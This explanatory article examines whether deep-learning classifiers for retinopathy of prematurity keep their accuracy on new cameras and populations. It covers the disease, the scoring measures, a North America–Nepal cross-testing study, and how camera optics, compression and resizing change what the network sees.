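# Do AI classifiers for retinopathy of prematurity work on new cameras and in new populations?

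## What does an ROP classifier look for, and how is it scored?

Retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) is an eye disease of premature infants in which blood vessels grow abnormally in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most cases settle without treatment. In the rest, the abnormal vessels can pull the retina off the back of the eye, permanently blinding the child. In *Artificial Intelligence in Retinopathy of Prematurity Diagnosis*, Scruggs, Chan and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that ROP blinds 20,000 babies each year, though timely care could often prevent it. Doctors catch the dangerous cases by examining preterm infants repeatedly, but many regions have too few doctors who can do this.

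That shortage is the main reason researchers have trained neural networks to read photographs of the infant retina. On images similar to their training images, the networks do about as well as experts. Whether they do as well at a hospital that uses a different camera or treats different infants depends partly on which sign of disease a network is trained to detect, and partly on how its testers count its mistakes.

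### The disease and the screening schedule

Retinal vessels start growing from the optic nerve at about 16 weeks of gestation and spread outward, stimulated by the low oxygen in the womb. Coyner (2021), in *Machine Learning for Disease Detection and Prediction in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, explains that when a baby is born prematurely, the outer retina has no vessels yet, and the extra oxygen that keeps the baby alive stops them from growing further. When the baby comes off the oxygen weeks later, the outer retina is short of oxygen, and the eye responds with vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF), a protein that makes new vessels sprout. In some infants this growth becomes uncontrolled. The new vessels are fragile and bleed, scars form over the bleeding, and the scars detach the retina as they shrink.

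Treatment targets VEGF, either by using a laser to destroy the vessel-free retina that produces it or by injecting drugs into the eye to block it directly. The best evidence of how much treatment helps comes from a trial of an older freezing method, which Fierson (2018) summarises for the American Academy of Pediatrics in *Screening Examination of Premature Infants for Retinopathy of Prematurity*. After 15 years, treatment had cut poor structural outcomes from 48% to 27%, and vision worse than 20/200 from 62% to 44%. The Academy recommends treating infants within 72 hours of finding disease that needs treatment. A missed case can therefore lead to loss of sight, which is far worse than the extra examination that follows a false alarm.

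In the United States, screening covers infants who weigh 1,500 g or less at birth or are born at 30 weeks' gestation or earlier, plus some larger infants with a difficult early course. *Retinopathy of prematurity* (Altit, Beltempo and colleagues, 2026), the Canadian Paediatric Society's current statement, recommends screening infants who weigh less than 1,200 g or are born before 30 weeks, plus slightly older infants who grow poorly or have an unstable course. Both countries time the first examination by postmenstrual age, which is gestational age at birth plus age since birth. Infants born at 22 to 27 weeks are first examined at 31 weeks' postmenstrual age, and those born later are first examined four weeks after birth. Follow-up examinations take place every one to three weeks, or sooner if the disease is close to the centre of the retina, until the retinal vessels have grown out or the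 disease has clearly regressed.

Most of these visits find nothing to treat. In the Canadian figures for 2022, half of the infants born before 31 weeks developed ROP and 15% of those needed treatment, or 7 or 8 of every 100 infants born that early. The examinations can also slow a baby's heartbeat or cause pauses in breathing. Some hospitals therefore have trained staff photograph the retina and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. The classifiers use these photographs, but Altit and colleagues note that the camera may not capture the far edge of the retina precisely.

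### Zone, stage and plus disease

Specialists describe what they see using the shared terms in the *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* (2021), which a committee from 17 countries agreed on.

Zone describes where the disease is on the retina, and disease nearer the centre of the retina is more dangerous. Zone I is a circle centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye, and its radius is twice the distance from the disc to the centre of sharp vision. Zone II is the ring around zone I that reaches the edge of the retina on the nose side, and zone III is the remaining crescent on the temple side.

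Stage describes the border between retina with blood vessels and retina without them. At stage 1, a thin, flat line marks the border. At stage 2, the line is a ridge with height and width. At stage 3, new vessels grow out of the ridge toward the inside of the eye. Stage 4 is partial detachment of the retina, and stage 5 is total detachment.

In plus disease, the vessels near the optic disc become wide and twisted. In pre-plus disease, they are abnormal but not enough to count as plus. Under the classification, these changes form a continuous spectrum from normal to plus, and experts place the cutoffs at different points.

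Doctors combine the three features to decide how to manage the disease. Type 1 ROP calls for treatment. It is any stage in zone I with plus disease, stage 3 in zone I even without plus disease, or stage 2 or 3 in zone II with plus disease. Type 2 ROP calls for close watching. It is stage 1 or 2 in zone I, or stage 3 in zone II, without plus disease in either zone. For screening, developers often target a broader category, more-than-mild ROP, which a 2025 overview in the magazine Retinal Physician defines as type 2 disease, pre-plus disease or anything worse. Infants who meet that definition go to a specialist.

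### From a photograph to a decision

Nearly all current classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The network receives a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with a value between 0 and 255 for every pixel. It slides a much smaller grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. In Coyner's example, a filter for diagonal lines gives a sum of 2 where it meets the whole diagonal, 1 where it meets part of it and 0 where there is none. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. The next layer runs its own filters over that map, and this repeats through many layers until the last ones compute a score for each diagnosis.

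The network learns its filters from thousands of photographs, each labelled with the diagnosis that counts as correct, called the reference standard. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in its predictions. The filters can pick up any feature that helps predict the label in those particular photographs, even one a doctor would not recognise as a sign of disease.

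A score is not yet a decision. The developer has to choose a threshold, above which an image or an infant counts as positive, and everything about the errors hangs on that choice. Suppose that an algorithm screens 1,000 infants, of whom 100 have more-than-mild ROP (the numbers are invented):

| | Algorithm positive | Algorithm negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More-than-mild ROP | 95 | 5 | 100 |
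| Mild or no ROP | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

Suppose an algorithm screens 1,000 infants, 100 of whom have the target disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased infants it flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of infants without the disease that it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged infants who have the disease, here 95 of 275, or about 35%. With a higher threshold, the algorithm might flag only 85 of the diseased infants and 45 of the others. Specificity would rise to 95% and PPV to about 65%, but the algorithm would miss 15 diseased infants instead of 5.

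Unlike sensitivity and specificity, PPV depends directly on how common the disease is. Writing *p* for the share of infants with disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If the algorithm in the table were used at a hospital where only 20 infants in 1,000 have more-than-mild ROP, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 19 infants who have it and 196 who don't. PPV would drop to 9% because there are fewer true cases, even though the algorithm still distinguishes between the two groups equally well.

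Two further measures do not depend on a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the algorithm orders 85,500 of them correctly (counting a tie as half). Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if every score at a new hospital came out one point too high, but many healthy infants would cross the old threshold.

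The precision-recall curve plots PPV (also called precision) against sensitivity (also called recall). The area under it, the AUPRC, puts more weight on false alarms when disease is rare. Its chance level is the share of diseased cases in the test set, rather than 0.5. That share is 0.10 for the infants in the table and 0.02 at the hospital with fewer cases. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be a modest result for the infants in the table and a much better one at that hospital, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the disease rate.

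### Reading the ridge or reading the vessels

Since the signs of ROP sit in two different parts of the retina, a network can go looking in either.

One design looks for the stage lesion, the line or ridge at the border. Scruggs and colleagues credit a group led by Mulay with the first network to find the ridge directly in a photograph. A later example, *Deep learning for the diagnosis of stage in retinopathy of prematurity*, reduces the task to a yes-or-no decision about whether the image shows any of stages 1 to 3. This design is appealing because the lesion defines the disease, and a network that finds it can detect the disease before the central vessels change. But a stage 1 lesion is a thin line, often faint, and it may lie far out in the retina, where the camera captures least. The operator has to aim at the right part of the retina, and the image has to be sharp enough to show the line.

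The other design grades the vessels around the optic disc, which are large and sit in the middle of a standard picture. Before neural networks, programs such as ROPTool measured the width and twisting of vessels with hand-written formulas, and people chose the cut-offs. In 2015 Ataer-Cansizoglu and colleagues used machine learning to find the combination of measurements that best matched the experts' judgments. According to Scruggs and colleagues, this method reached 95% accuracy with a wide view of the retina, but less than 85% when the developers cropped the images to the narrow field of the standard reference photograph. The amount of retina in the frame therefore affected accuracy even with the same eyes and the same camera. The method also required someone to trace the vessels by hand. Worrall and colleagues removed that step in 2016 with what was probably the first convolutional network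 to diagnose plus disease without human help.

Two years later, Brown, Campbell and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known vessel grader, i-ROP DL, in *Automated Diagnosis of Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*. They trained the algorithm, which belongs to the Imaging and Informatics in ROP consortium, on 5,511 photographs from seven centres in the United States and one in Mexico, all taken with Natus's RetCam, a contact camera. The reference standard combined three graders' readings of each image with the bedside diagnosis, and classed 82.3% of the images as normal, 14.6% as pre-plus and 3.1% as plus.

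The algorithm uses two networks. The first turns the photograph into a map in which each pixel holds the probability, from 0 to 1, that it belongs to a vessel. The second takes only that map as input and returns three probabilities, for normal, pre-plus and plus. It had learned general image features from 1.2 million everyday photographs before it was trained on retinal images. Brown and colleagues used the vessel map to remove differences in pigmentation, lighting and other disease that could bias the training. In principle, this should also help with unfamiliar images, provided that the first network still finds the vessels in them.

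Brown and colleagues first tested the algorithm by cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the images and testing it on the remaining fifth in rotation. The mean AUROC was 0.98 for plus disease and 0.94 for telling normal from abnormal vessels. They then compared the algorithm with eight experts on 100 images that were not used in training. It graded 91 correctly, while the experts averaged 82, with a range from 77 to 94. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones, was 0.92, higher than that of six of the eight experts. Sensitivity and specificity were 93% and 94% for plus disease, and 100% and 94% for pre-plus or worse. None of its nine errors confused plus with normal.

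These results are strong, but the test set was small and favorable to the classifier. Only 15 of the 100 images showed plus disease, so the 93% sensitivity means it detected 14 of 15, and one more miss would have lowered that to 87%. The test images came from the same RetCam database as the training images, and disease was much more common among them than in ordinary screening. The 14 true and 5 false positives give a PPV of 74% on the test set, but at the 3.1% rate of plus disease in the training images, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about a third. Brown and colleagues wrote that the effect of image quality, camera and field of view on the output was unknown.

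The consortium later turned the three categories into a continuous vascular severity score from 1 (most normal) to 9 (most severe). The idea came from seeing that experts disagreed over the labels but ranked images from mild to severe in much the same order. In *Monitoring Disease Progression with a Quantitative Severity Scale for Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Taylor, Brown and colleagues (2019) applied the score to one central photograph from each of 5,255 examinations of 871 infants. The median score was 1.1 with no ROP, 1.5 with mild ROP, 4.6 with type 2 or pre-plus disease and 7.5 with disease that needed treatment.

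The median scores are well spaced, but the scores around them vary widely. A quarter of the examinations with type 2 or pre-plus disease scored 2.4 or lower, while a quarter of those with mild ROP scored 3.4 or higher. Any threshold between those groups will therefore miss some more-than-mild cases, flag some mild ones, or both. A threshold that catches nearly all the more-than-mild cases has to be low, and a small drift in the scores would then move many infants across it. The scores also distinguish eyes that will need treatment better at later examinations. At 30 to 32 weeks' postmenstrual age, eyes that later needed treatment had a median score only 0.06 higher than the others, but by 34 to 36 weeks the difference was 3.56.

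A network that grades only the central vessels can partly stand in for one that looks at the ridge. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning–Derived Quantitative Retinopathy of Prematurity Severity Scale* (Campbell, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared a vessel-based score with bedside findings from 6,344 examinations. The score rose with higher stage, with disease nearer the centre and with a longer stretch of stage 3, each independently of the others. The central vessels therefore carry information about the border, but a correlation across many eyes does not guarantee that the score will be right for any one of them. Type 2 ROP has no plus disease by definition, and neither does one form of type 1, so a vessel grader can catch such an eye only if its vessels have already begun to change.

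Many systems combine these designs. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of retinopathy of prematurity by image-based deep learning*, used 36,231 labelled images to train one network that sorts whole photographs into four grades of severity and another that detects the stage and plus disease. The platform in *Automated Explainable Multidimensional Deep Learning Platform of Retinal Images* has five classifiers, including one each for stage, pre-plus and plus disease, and image quality. A combined system can flag an eye that shows only one of the signs, but it also has more components that could perform worse on images from an unfamiliar camera.

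### Images, eyes, examinations and infants

An accuracy figure also depends on whether the testers counted images, eyes, examinations or infants. One examination produces several photographs of each eye, and one infant has several examinations. Brown and colleagues had 5,511 images from 898 infants. They put all of each infant's images in either the training set or the test set, because images of the same infant resemble each other and the network could otherwise have scored well by recognising eyes it had been trained on.

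A network's sensitivity and specificity can differ depending on whether it is scored per image or per examination. In a comparison of earlier systems, Tong and colleagues list Worrall's network with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 98.3% per image, but 94.7% and 95.4% per examination, with about four images to an examination. If one positive image is enough to flag the eye, each extra image adds a chance of both detecting disease and raising a false alarm, so sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall, as they did here.

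Repeated examinations have a similar effect. If the algorithm misses disease in an infant one week, it may still detect it the next, in time for treatment, so sensitivity per infant can be higher than sensitivity per examination. False alarms also accumulate. At a specificity of 95% per examination, an infant without disease would have an 81% chance of getting through four examinations without a false alarm if the errors were independent. They are probably correlated, because whatever caused an error in one eye is likely to still be there a week later, so the real figure should fall between 81% and 95%. The number of visits varies a good deal between programmes. The test data for *Multinational external validation of autonomous retinopathy of prematurity* included 6,245 examinations from 1,545 infants in the American programme, about four each, and 5,635 from 2,699 in the Indian one, about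 two each.

An algorithm's score also depends on which photographs are excluded. Brown and colleagues left out images that at least two of the three graders had found unacceptable, along with all eyes at stage 4 or 5. In clinical use, an algorithm needs its own quality check to reject unreadable images. If testers calculate sensitivity only on the images that pass, a strict check can make the algorithm look better while leaving more infants without a result, who still need an examination.

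## What happened when a staging network was tested on another country's camera?

Most early accuracy figures for ROP networks came from a single camera, the RetCam. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) pooled nine studies in *Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms for the Diagnosis of Retinopathy of Prematurity*, every study that named its camera had used the RetCam. They cautioned that a network trained on one dataset is specific to it and may be unreliable on others. Other cameras remained rare. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for the Diagnosis and Staging of Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Nikolaidou, Moutzouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies published before 2024. Twelve had used only the RetCam, and only one included images from a camera made by Forus Health, the maker of the 3nethra.

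In *Deep learning for the diagnosis of stage in retinopathy of prematurity* (2021), Jimmy Chen, Aaron Coyner and colleagues trained two networks of the same kind, each on images from a different part of the world, and then tested each network on images from the other's region. Both did worse on the unfamiliar images, but in different ways, and only one of the two problems has a simple remedy.

### Two datasets and three models

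The North American dataset contained 5,943 RetCam images from nine institutions. The Nepali dataset contained 5,049 images from four hospitals, all taken with the 3nethra. (These counts are from the published abstract; the author manuscript lists 6,247 and 4,647.) The images came from routine screening. The team included ophthalmologists from the Tilganga Institute of Ophthalmology in Kathmandu and researchers in Portland, Chicago and Boston.

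One to three expert graders labelled each image by whether it showed stage 1, 2 or 3 disease, so the network had to find the lesion itself. Coyner explains that doctors record the lesion's extent in 30-degree sectors. Because it may occupy only part of the border, one photograph of a diseased eye may show it while the next does not.

Chen and colleagues trained one model on the North American images, one on the Nepali images and one on both. They held back 247 North American and 708 Nepali images for testing, and ran every model on both test sets.

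| Training images | North American test set (RetCam, 247 images) | Nepali test set (3nethra, 708 images) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | AUROC 0.99, AUPRC 0.98, sensitivity 94% | AUROC 0.96, AUPRC 0.88, sensitivity 52% |
| Nepal | AUROC 0.62, AUPRC 0.36, sensitivity 44% | AUROC 0.97, AUPRC 0.91, sensitivity 73% |
| Both | sensitivity 98% | sensitivity 82% |

Both models had similarly low sensitivity on the other region's images, too low for screening. The North American model found 52% of the lesions in the Nepali images, and the Nepali model found 44% of those in the North American images.

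The other two measures, AUROC and AUPRC, show that the North American model ranked the other country's images much better than the Nepali model did. On the Nepali test set, the North American model had an AUROC of 0.96 and an AUPRC of 0.88, close to the 0.97 and 0.91 of the model trained on Nepali images. The AUPRC values are directly comparable because both models were tested on the same 708 images, with the same share of disease. The North American model missed half of the lesions, but it still put the images in nearly the right order, from least to most likely to show a lesion. On the North American images, the Nepali model had an AUROC of 0.62, not far above chance, while the North American model reached 0.99.

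### A misplaced threshold and a lost ranking

If a model's scores all come out lower on a new camera's images, many diseased images can fall below the old threshold. The model can then miss half of the lesions and still rank images well.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the sizes involved. It is an illustration and not part of the study by Chen and colleagues. Assume that the scores of healthy images follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of diseased images follow one of the same width with mean *d*. Write *t* for the threshold and Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Then:

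specificity = Φ(*t*)

sensitivity = Φ(*d* − *t*)

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

The last line holds because the AUROC is the probability that a random diseased score exceeds a random healthy one, and the diseased score minus the healthy score has mean *d* and standard deviation √2.

For the North American model on Nepali images, an AUROC of 0.96 gives *d* = 2.48. At a sensitivity of 52%, the threshold is 2.43, and about 99% of healthy images score below it. This threshold is extremely strict. Lowering it to 1.28 would reduce specificity to 90% but raise sensitivity to about 88%.

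The Nepali model had an AUROC of 0.62 on North American images, which gives *d* = 0.43, so its scores for images with and without lesions overlap heavily. Its sensitivity of 44% implies a specificity of about 72%. Raising the threshold to reach 90% specificity would cut sensitivity to about 20%. Lowering it until the model caught 90% of the lesions would make it flag about 80% of the healthy images too.

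| Model and test images | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American model, Nepali images | as used | 52% | 99% |
| | moved to 90% specificity | 88% | 90% |
| Nepali model, North American images | as used | 44% | 72% |
| | moved to 90% specificity | 20% | 90% |

*The sensitivities at the thresholds "as used" are the measured ones. All the other figures follow from the assumed distributions.*

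These figures assume that the scores for diseased and healthy images form two bell curves of equal width. Real network scores usually bunch up near 0 and 1 instead, but that alone doesn't change the figures, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves every pair of sensitivity and specificity the same. The assumption of equal width is more doubtful. If scores varied much more among diseased images than among healthy ones, the figures would change.

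The main contrast holds whatever the shape of the ROC curve. Among all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, the share with the diseased image above a given threshold and the healthy image below it equals sensitivity times specificity. The diseased image scores higher in all of these pairs, so the product cannot exceed the AUROC, which is the share of all pairs ranked correctly. With an AUROC of 0.62, no threshold can reach even 80% on both measures, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64.

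The same counting shows that the North American model's threshold was strict. At an AUROC of 0.96, 4% of pairs are in the wrong order. The model put 48% of the diseased images below its threshold, and each of those forms a wrongly ordered pair with every healthy image above the threshold. At most 0.04 / 0.48, or about 8%, of healthy images can therefore have been above the threshold. Allowing for rounding, specificity was at least roughly 90%, whatever the distributions of scores.

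A threshold that is too strict is also hard to notice in use. If 200 of 1,000 images showed a lesion, an algorithm with 52% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 104 images correctly and 8 wrongly. Staff who reviewed only the flagged images would find the algorithm right 93% of the time and would not see the 96 lesions it missed. To discover the problem, someone has to examine the images that the algorithm did not flag.

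A hospital can correct a misplaced threshold without retraining the network by using local photographs that an expert has labelled. These need to include enough diseased images to show where their scores lie, which may take a while to collect where disease is rare. If the network no longer ranks images correctly, the hospital needs to retrain it or use a different one.

The threshold may also partly explain the Nepali model's weak result on Nepali images. It found only 73% of the lesions, although its AUROC was 0.97. Under the same assumptions, it would have found about 92% at a specificity of 90%. Its low sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that it failed to learn what a lesion looks like.

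### Camera and country changed together

Chen and colleagues concluded that performance depends on how similar the training and testing populations are, but their results fit other explanations equally well. All the North American images came from a RetCam and all the Nepali images from a 3nethra, so it's impossible to tell from these results how much of either drop came from the camera and how much from the infants. The operators and hospitals also differed, and perhaps the severity of the lesions and the habits of the graders did too.

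In a Modern Retina (2025) interview, the study's last author, J. Peter Campbell, listed several factors that can stop an algorithm from working in a new setting, including image quality, the cameras' technical specifications, illumination and demographic differences. *Research on the construction of an AI diagnostic model for plus disease*, a 2026 paper, attributes the loss of accuracy in its introduction to differences in retinal structure and lesions between ethnic groups. The swap between North America and Nepal cannot show which explanation is right.

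The later paper *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for retinopathy of prematurity* tested i-ROP DL, the vessel grader trained on RetCam images, on 3nethra images from Nepal. i-ROP DL scored above 0.99 on both reported accuracy measures. So a network trained on one camera can work on Nepali 3nethra images, at least when its task is to grade the large central vessels rather than find a faint line near the edge. This agrees with the North American model's good ranking, but it provides little evidence about the reverse test, from 3nethra to RetCam, where the ranking collapsed. Separating the camera's effect from that of the infants takes a different design, such as the comparison of RetCam and 3nethra images that the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2024) describes in a test that included an Indian screening programme.

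### Why did only one ranking collapse?

The difference between the North American and Nepali images is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why one model kept its ranking ability and the other lost most of it. The training sets, or what each model learned from them, must also have differed.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in AUROC, even though the North American test set had only 247 images. If we assume for illustration that 80 of them showed a lesion, the 95% confidence interval around the AUROC of 0.62 would run from about 0.54 to 0.70. Having several images of the same infant would widen the interval, but not nearly enough to reach 0.99. A difference in disease prevalence cannot explain the drop either, because the AUROC compares diseased images with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each.

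Training set size also looks like a weak explanation. The North American dataset was only 18% larger than the Nepali one by the published counts, and 34% larger by the manuscript's counts. The Nepali model had enough examples to reach an AUROC of 0.97 on Nepali images.

Variety in the training data is a more plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that more heterogeneous training data improves performance. They make that argument about combining the two datasets, but it could also apply to each dataset separately. Images from nine institutions probably covered a wider range of operators, lighting and infants than images from four hospitals. A network trained on more varied images of healthy eyes should be less likely to rely on features peculiar to one place. This is an inference from their general argument, though, and the number of institutions is only a rough guide to how varied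 the images were.

The Nepali model may also have learned features that helped on 3nethra images but caused errors on RetCam ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest one way this could happen in ROP networks generally. Networks first trained on everyday photographs tend to rely on texture more than shape, whereas the signs of ROP mostly involve shape. Fine texture depends partly on the camera, so a network that used it could make errors when the camera changed. The worked example weakly supports this explanation. It implies that the Nepali model's specificity fell from about 98% on Nepali images to 72% on North American ones, which would mean that many healthy RetCam images contained something the model associated with disease. But this evidence rests on assumed distributions, and a preference for texture should also have hurt the North American model, unless the Nepali images contained more misleading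 texture.

A different mix of lesions could have contributed. The label "stage 1, 2 or 3" covers lesions that look quite different, and their proportions can be very uneven. In the dataset that Rao and colleagues (2023) used to train a later detector, stage 2 images outnumbered stage 3 images by about ten to one. A model trained mostly on the ridges of stage 2 might well miss the thin lines of stage 1, but it would not obviously start flagging healthy eyes. The mix of lesions therefore probably explains missed disease better than it explains a ranking close to chance.

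The most likely of these explanations seems to be that a narrower training set let the model learn local peculiarities, but the evidence for it is thin. Researchers could test it by training several models, each on images from a different hospital, and checking whether those trained on the least varied images performed worst on images from elsewhere. They could also look at which parts of the healthy RetCam images raised the Nepali model's scores. Reflections or dark corners would point to the camera as the likely cause, while normal features of the retina would point to differences in the infants.

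### Training on both datasets

The third model, trained on both sets of images, found 98% of the lesions in the North American test set and 82% of those in the Nepali one. It did better than the models trained only on images from the same place as the test set, which found 94% and 73%, so adding foreign images did not weaken performance on local ones. The gain was much larger over the models trained only on images from the other place, which found 44% in North America and 52% in Nepal.

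However, the combined model's training images not only came from two cameras and two populations but were also about twice as numerous, at nearly 11,000. More images from the same place might also have improved the results. To isolate the effect of variety, one could train a model on an equal mix of images from the two countries, no larger than either original dataset. If it still matched or beat the single-country models, variety would explain the result. Dataset size is a much less convincing explanation for the rise from 44% to 98% on RetCam images, where the obvious cause is that the combined model had trained on such images and the Nepali model had not.

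The improvements over the local models are also less certain than they look. Sensitivity can rise because a model ranks images better or because its threshold is more lenient. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a more lenient threshold alone could have raised the Nepali model's sensitivity on its own images from 73% to 82%, while lowering specificity only from 98% to 96%. The North American gain is small in absolute terms. The Nepali model had an AUPRC of 0.36 on the North American test images, and a model that ranks better than chance normally has an AUPRC above the share of images with a lesion. This suggests that no more than about 36% of the images, or 90 at most, showed a lesion, so the increase from 94% to 98% would be three or four images.

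Chen and colleagues write that a more varied training set can improve both internal and external performance. However, neither test set was strictly external for the combined model, because it had trained on images from both countries and both cameras. The model's results support including images from the intended camera and population in the training set. Rao and colleagues later did this within a single Indian programme, training on 20,536 RetCam images and 5,446 from the Forus camera. Finding out whether a network trained on two cameras would also do better on a third would require a test set from a camera that none of the three models had seen.

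## How does a change of camera alter what the network sees?

The swap between North America and Nepal changed both the camera and the infants, so it could not isolate the camera's effect. Two cameras aimed at the same retina can produce different pixel values at every step between the eye and the network, and those values are the network's only input.

### Lens, light and sensor

The RetCam, 3nethra and ICON cameras all have to touch the eye. *Screening for ROP* (Vinekar, 2017) describes an Indian programme in which nurses dilate the baby's pupils, a wire speculum holds the eyelids open, and the camera rests on the cornea with a coupling agent in between. The lens determines how much of the retina fits into one picture. Vinekar counts 120° or more as wide-field for ROP, because the disease affects the outer part of the retina first.

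Cameras differ in field of view. Timkovič, Nowaková and colleagues (2024), in *Retinal Image Dataset of Infants and Retinopathy of Prematurity*, published 6,004 images from a Czech hospital that used two RetCam models and an ICON. They list 130° for the RetCams and 100° for the ICON. The 3nethra Neo covers 120°, according to Vinekar and Bhende (2018), in *Innovations in technology and service delivery to improve Retinopathy of Prematurity care*. A smartphone with a lens covers less. Derks, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening*, put the upper limit at 90°, while Lin, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of RetCam and Smartphone-Based Photography for Retinopathy of Prematurity Screening*, estimated 50° to 65° for the attachment they tested.

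| Camera | Field of view | Image size (pixels) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetCam 3 | 120° to 130° with the widest lenses | 640 × 480 | about $100,000 |
| RetCam Envision | 130° | 1440 × 1080 | — |
| 3nethra Neo | 120° | 2040 × 2040 | a sixth of the RetCam's price in India (2018) |
| ICON | 100° | 1240 × 1240 | — |
| Smartphone with lens | 50° to 65° in one test, up to 90° | depends on the phone | $120 for one attachment |

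*Vinekar and Bhende give a higher RetCam price for India, over $125,000, which would put the Neo at about $21,000.*

Cameras sold under the same name can have different sensors and lenses. Vinekar and Bhende list a RetCam sensor of 1800 × 1600 pixels, which matches neither RetCam in the Czech hospital. In *Effective field of view of wide-field fundus photography*, Ji, Zaidi and colleagues (2022) had to multiply distances measured on newer RetCam images by 0.4 to make them comparable with older ones, so the same vessel was two and a half times as many pixels wide on the newer sensor. Natus sells an 80° lens for the RetCam Envision, and a later 3nethra, the neo HD, has a 150° field according to Innolitics's device database (2025). If a paper's only description is "RetCam images", it may therefore cover several kinds of image.

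The light source affects colour and contrast. The RetCam 3 uses a halogen lamp outside the handpiece, the 3nethra Neo a warm LED, and the ICON an LED inside the handpiece. These lights contain different mixes of wavelengths, so the same patch of retina can give different red, green and blue values. The path of the light also affects the image. *Innovations in wide angle retinal imaging*, a promotional article in The Ophthalmologist, explains that older cameras send light through the pupil at an angle, which scatters some of it back into the picture, whereas the ICON sends it in as a ring and collects the image through the middle. Unlike the RetCams, the ICON also lets the operator adjust the sensor's gain (its electronic amplification), so two operators with the same ICON can produce images of quite different brightness.

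Timkovič and colleagues found the intensity of vessels, optic disc and lesions so different between the RetCam 3 and the ICON that they tested their image filters separately on each. They also ran a program that outlines lesions, mostly haemorrhages, by a fixed procedure rather than by learning from examples. It covered 88% of the lesion area on RetCam 3 images and 99% on ICON images, but its overlap with the experts' outlines was slightly worse on the ICON, with a Dice score of 0.78 against 0.81 (1 is a perfect match). Together, these averages imply that about 25% of the area it outlined on RetCam 3 images was not lesion, compared with 36% on ICON images. The test covered only 30 RetCam 3 and 20 ICON images, with different lesions on each, but it suggests that a new camera can cause errors even in software that was not trained on images from the old one.

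Human readers also reach different decisions on different cameras. Vinekar and Bhende report a pilot study in which two observers read 3nethra and RetCam images of more than 128 infants without knowing the other results. Measured against the RetCam, the 3nethra had a sensitivity of 97% to 99% and a specificity of 75% to 81%. Some of the disagreement would probably have appeared even if the observers had read the same RetCam images twice.

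Focus and glare vary between examinations, whatever the camera. A baby cannot hold still or look where asked, and a poorly dilated pupil lets in less light. *Image Pre-processing for Improving Deep Learning Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2023) describes over-saturated and unevenly lit images as a consistent problem with the RetCam. A hospital's technique can therefore make its images differ from the training images, even if both sets were taken with the same model of camera.

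### Compression, cropping and resizing

The camera's software then saves the picture in a file format that can discard detail, so an image with more pixels may not give the network proportionally more detail. *HVDROPDB datasets for research in retinopathy of prematurity* (Agrawal, Walambe and colleagues, 2023) describes images from two cameras, a RetCam and a 3nethra, at one eye hospital in Pune. The 3nethra images have nearly 14 times as many pixels as the RetCam images, but their files are about a third of the size (223 KB against 623 KB). The RetCam files are PNGs, which preserve every pixel value, while the 3nethra files are JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space. These JPEGs use less than half a bit per pixel, compared with 24 bits before compression, so some of the extra detail from the larger sensor has probably been lost before any network receives the image.

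Most of the remaining difference in resolution disappears when the developer shrinks the images to the network's input size, often 224 × 224 pixels. Differences in scale do not disappear. Suppose that an image 130° wide and another 100° wide both end up 224 pixels wide, and that degrees are spread evenly across the picture:

| | RetCam 3 (130°) | ICON (100°) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per degree in the original | 640 / 130 = 4.9 | 1240 / 100 = 12.4 |
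| Pixels per degree after resizing | 224 / 130 = 1.7 | 224 / 100 = 2.2 |
| Width of a vessel covering 1° | 1.7 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| Width of a line covering 0.3° | 0.5 pixels | 0.7 pixels |

The vessel looks 30% wider in the ICON image, although the eye is the same. Since widening is one of the two signs of plus disease, a vessel grader trained only on the wider view could mistake the magnification for disease. A grader trained on the narrower view could miss real widening.

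The 30% is probably not exact, because real lenses do not spread degrees evenly across the picture. Ji and colleagues converted pixels to degrees by assuming that a point at angle θ from the centre of the picture lies at a distance proportional to tan θ. On that assumption, the ratio at the centre is tan 65° / tan 50°, or 1.8, so the vessel would look 80% wider.

Resizing also reduces the contrast of the thin line once it is narrower than a pixel, because it averages the line with the retina on either side. A line half a pixel wide keeps about half its contrast, and a faint stage 1 line may have little contrast to begin with. The averaging blurs the edges of a vessel two pixels wide but otherwise hardly affects it.

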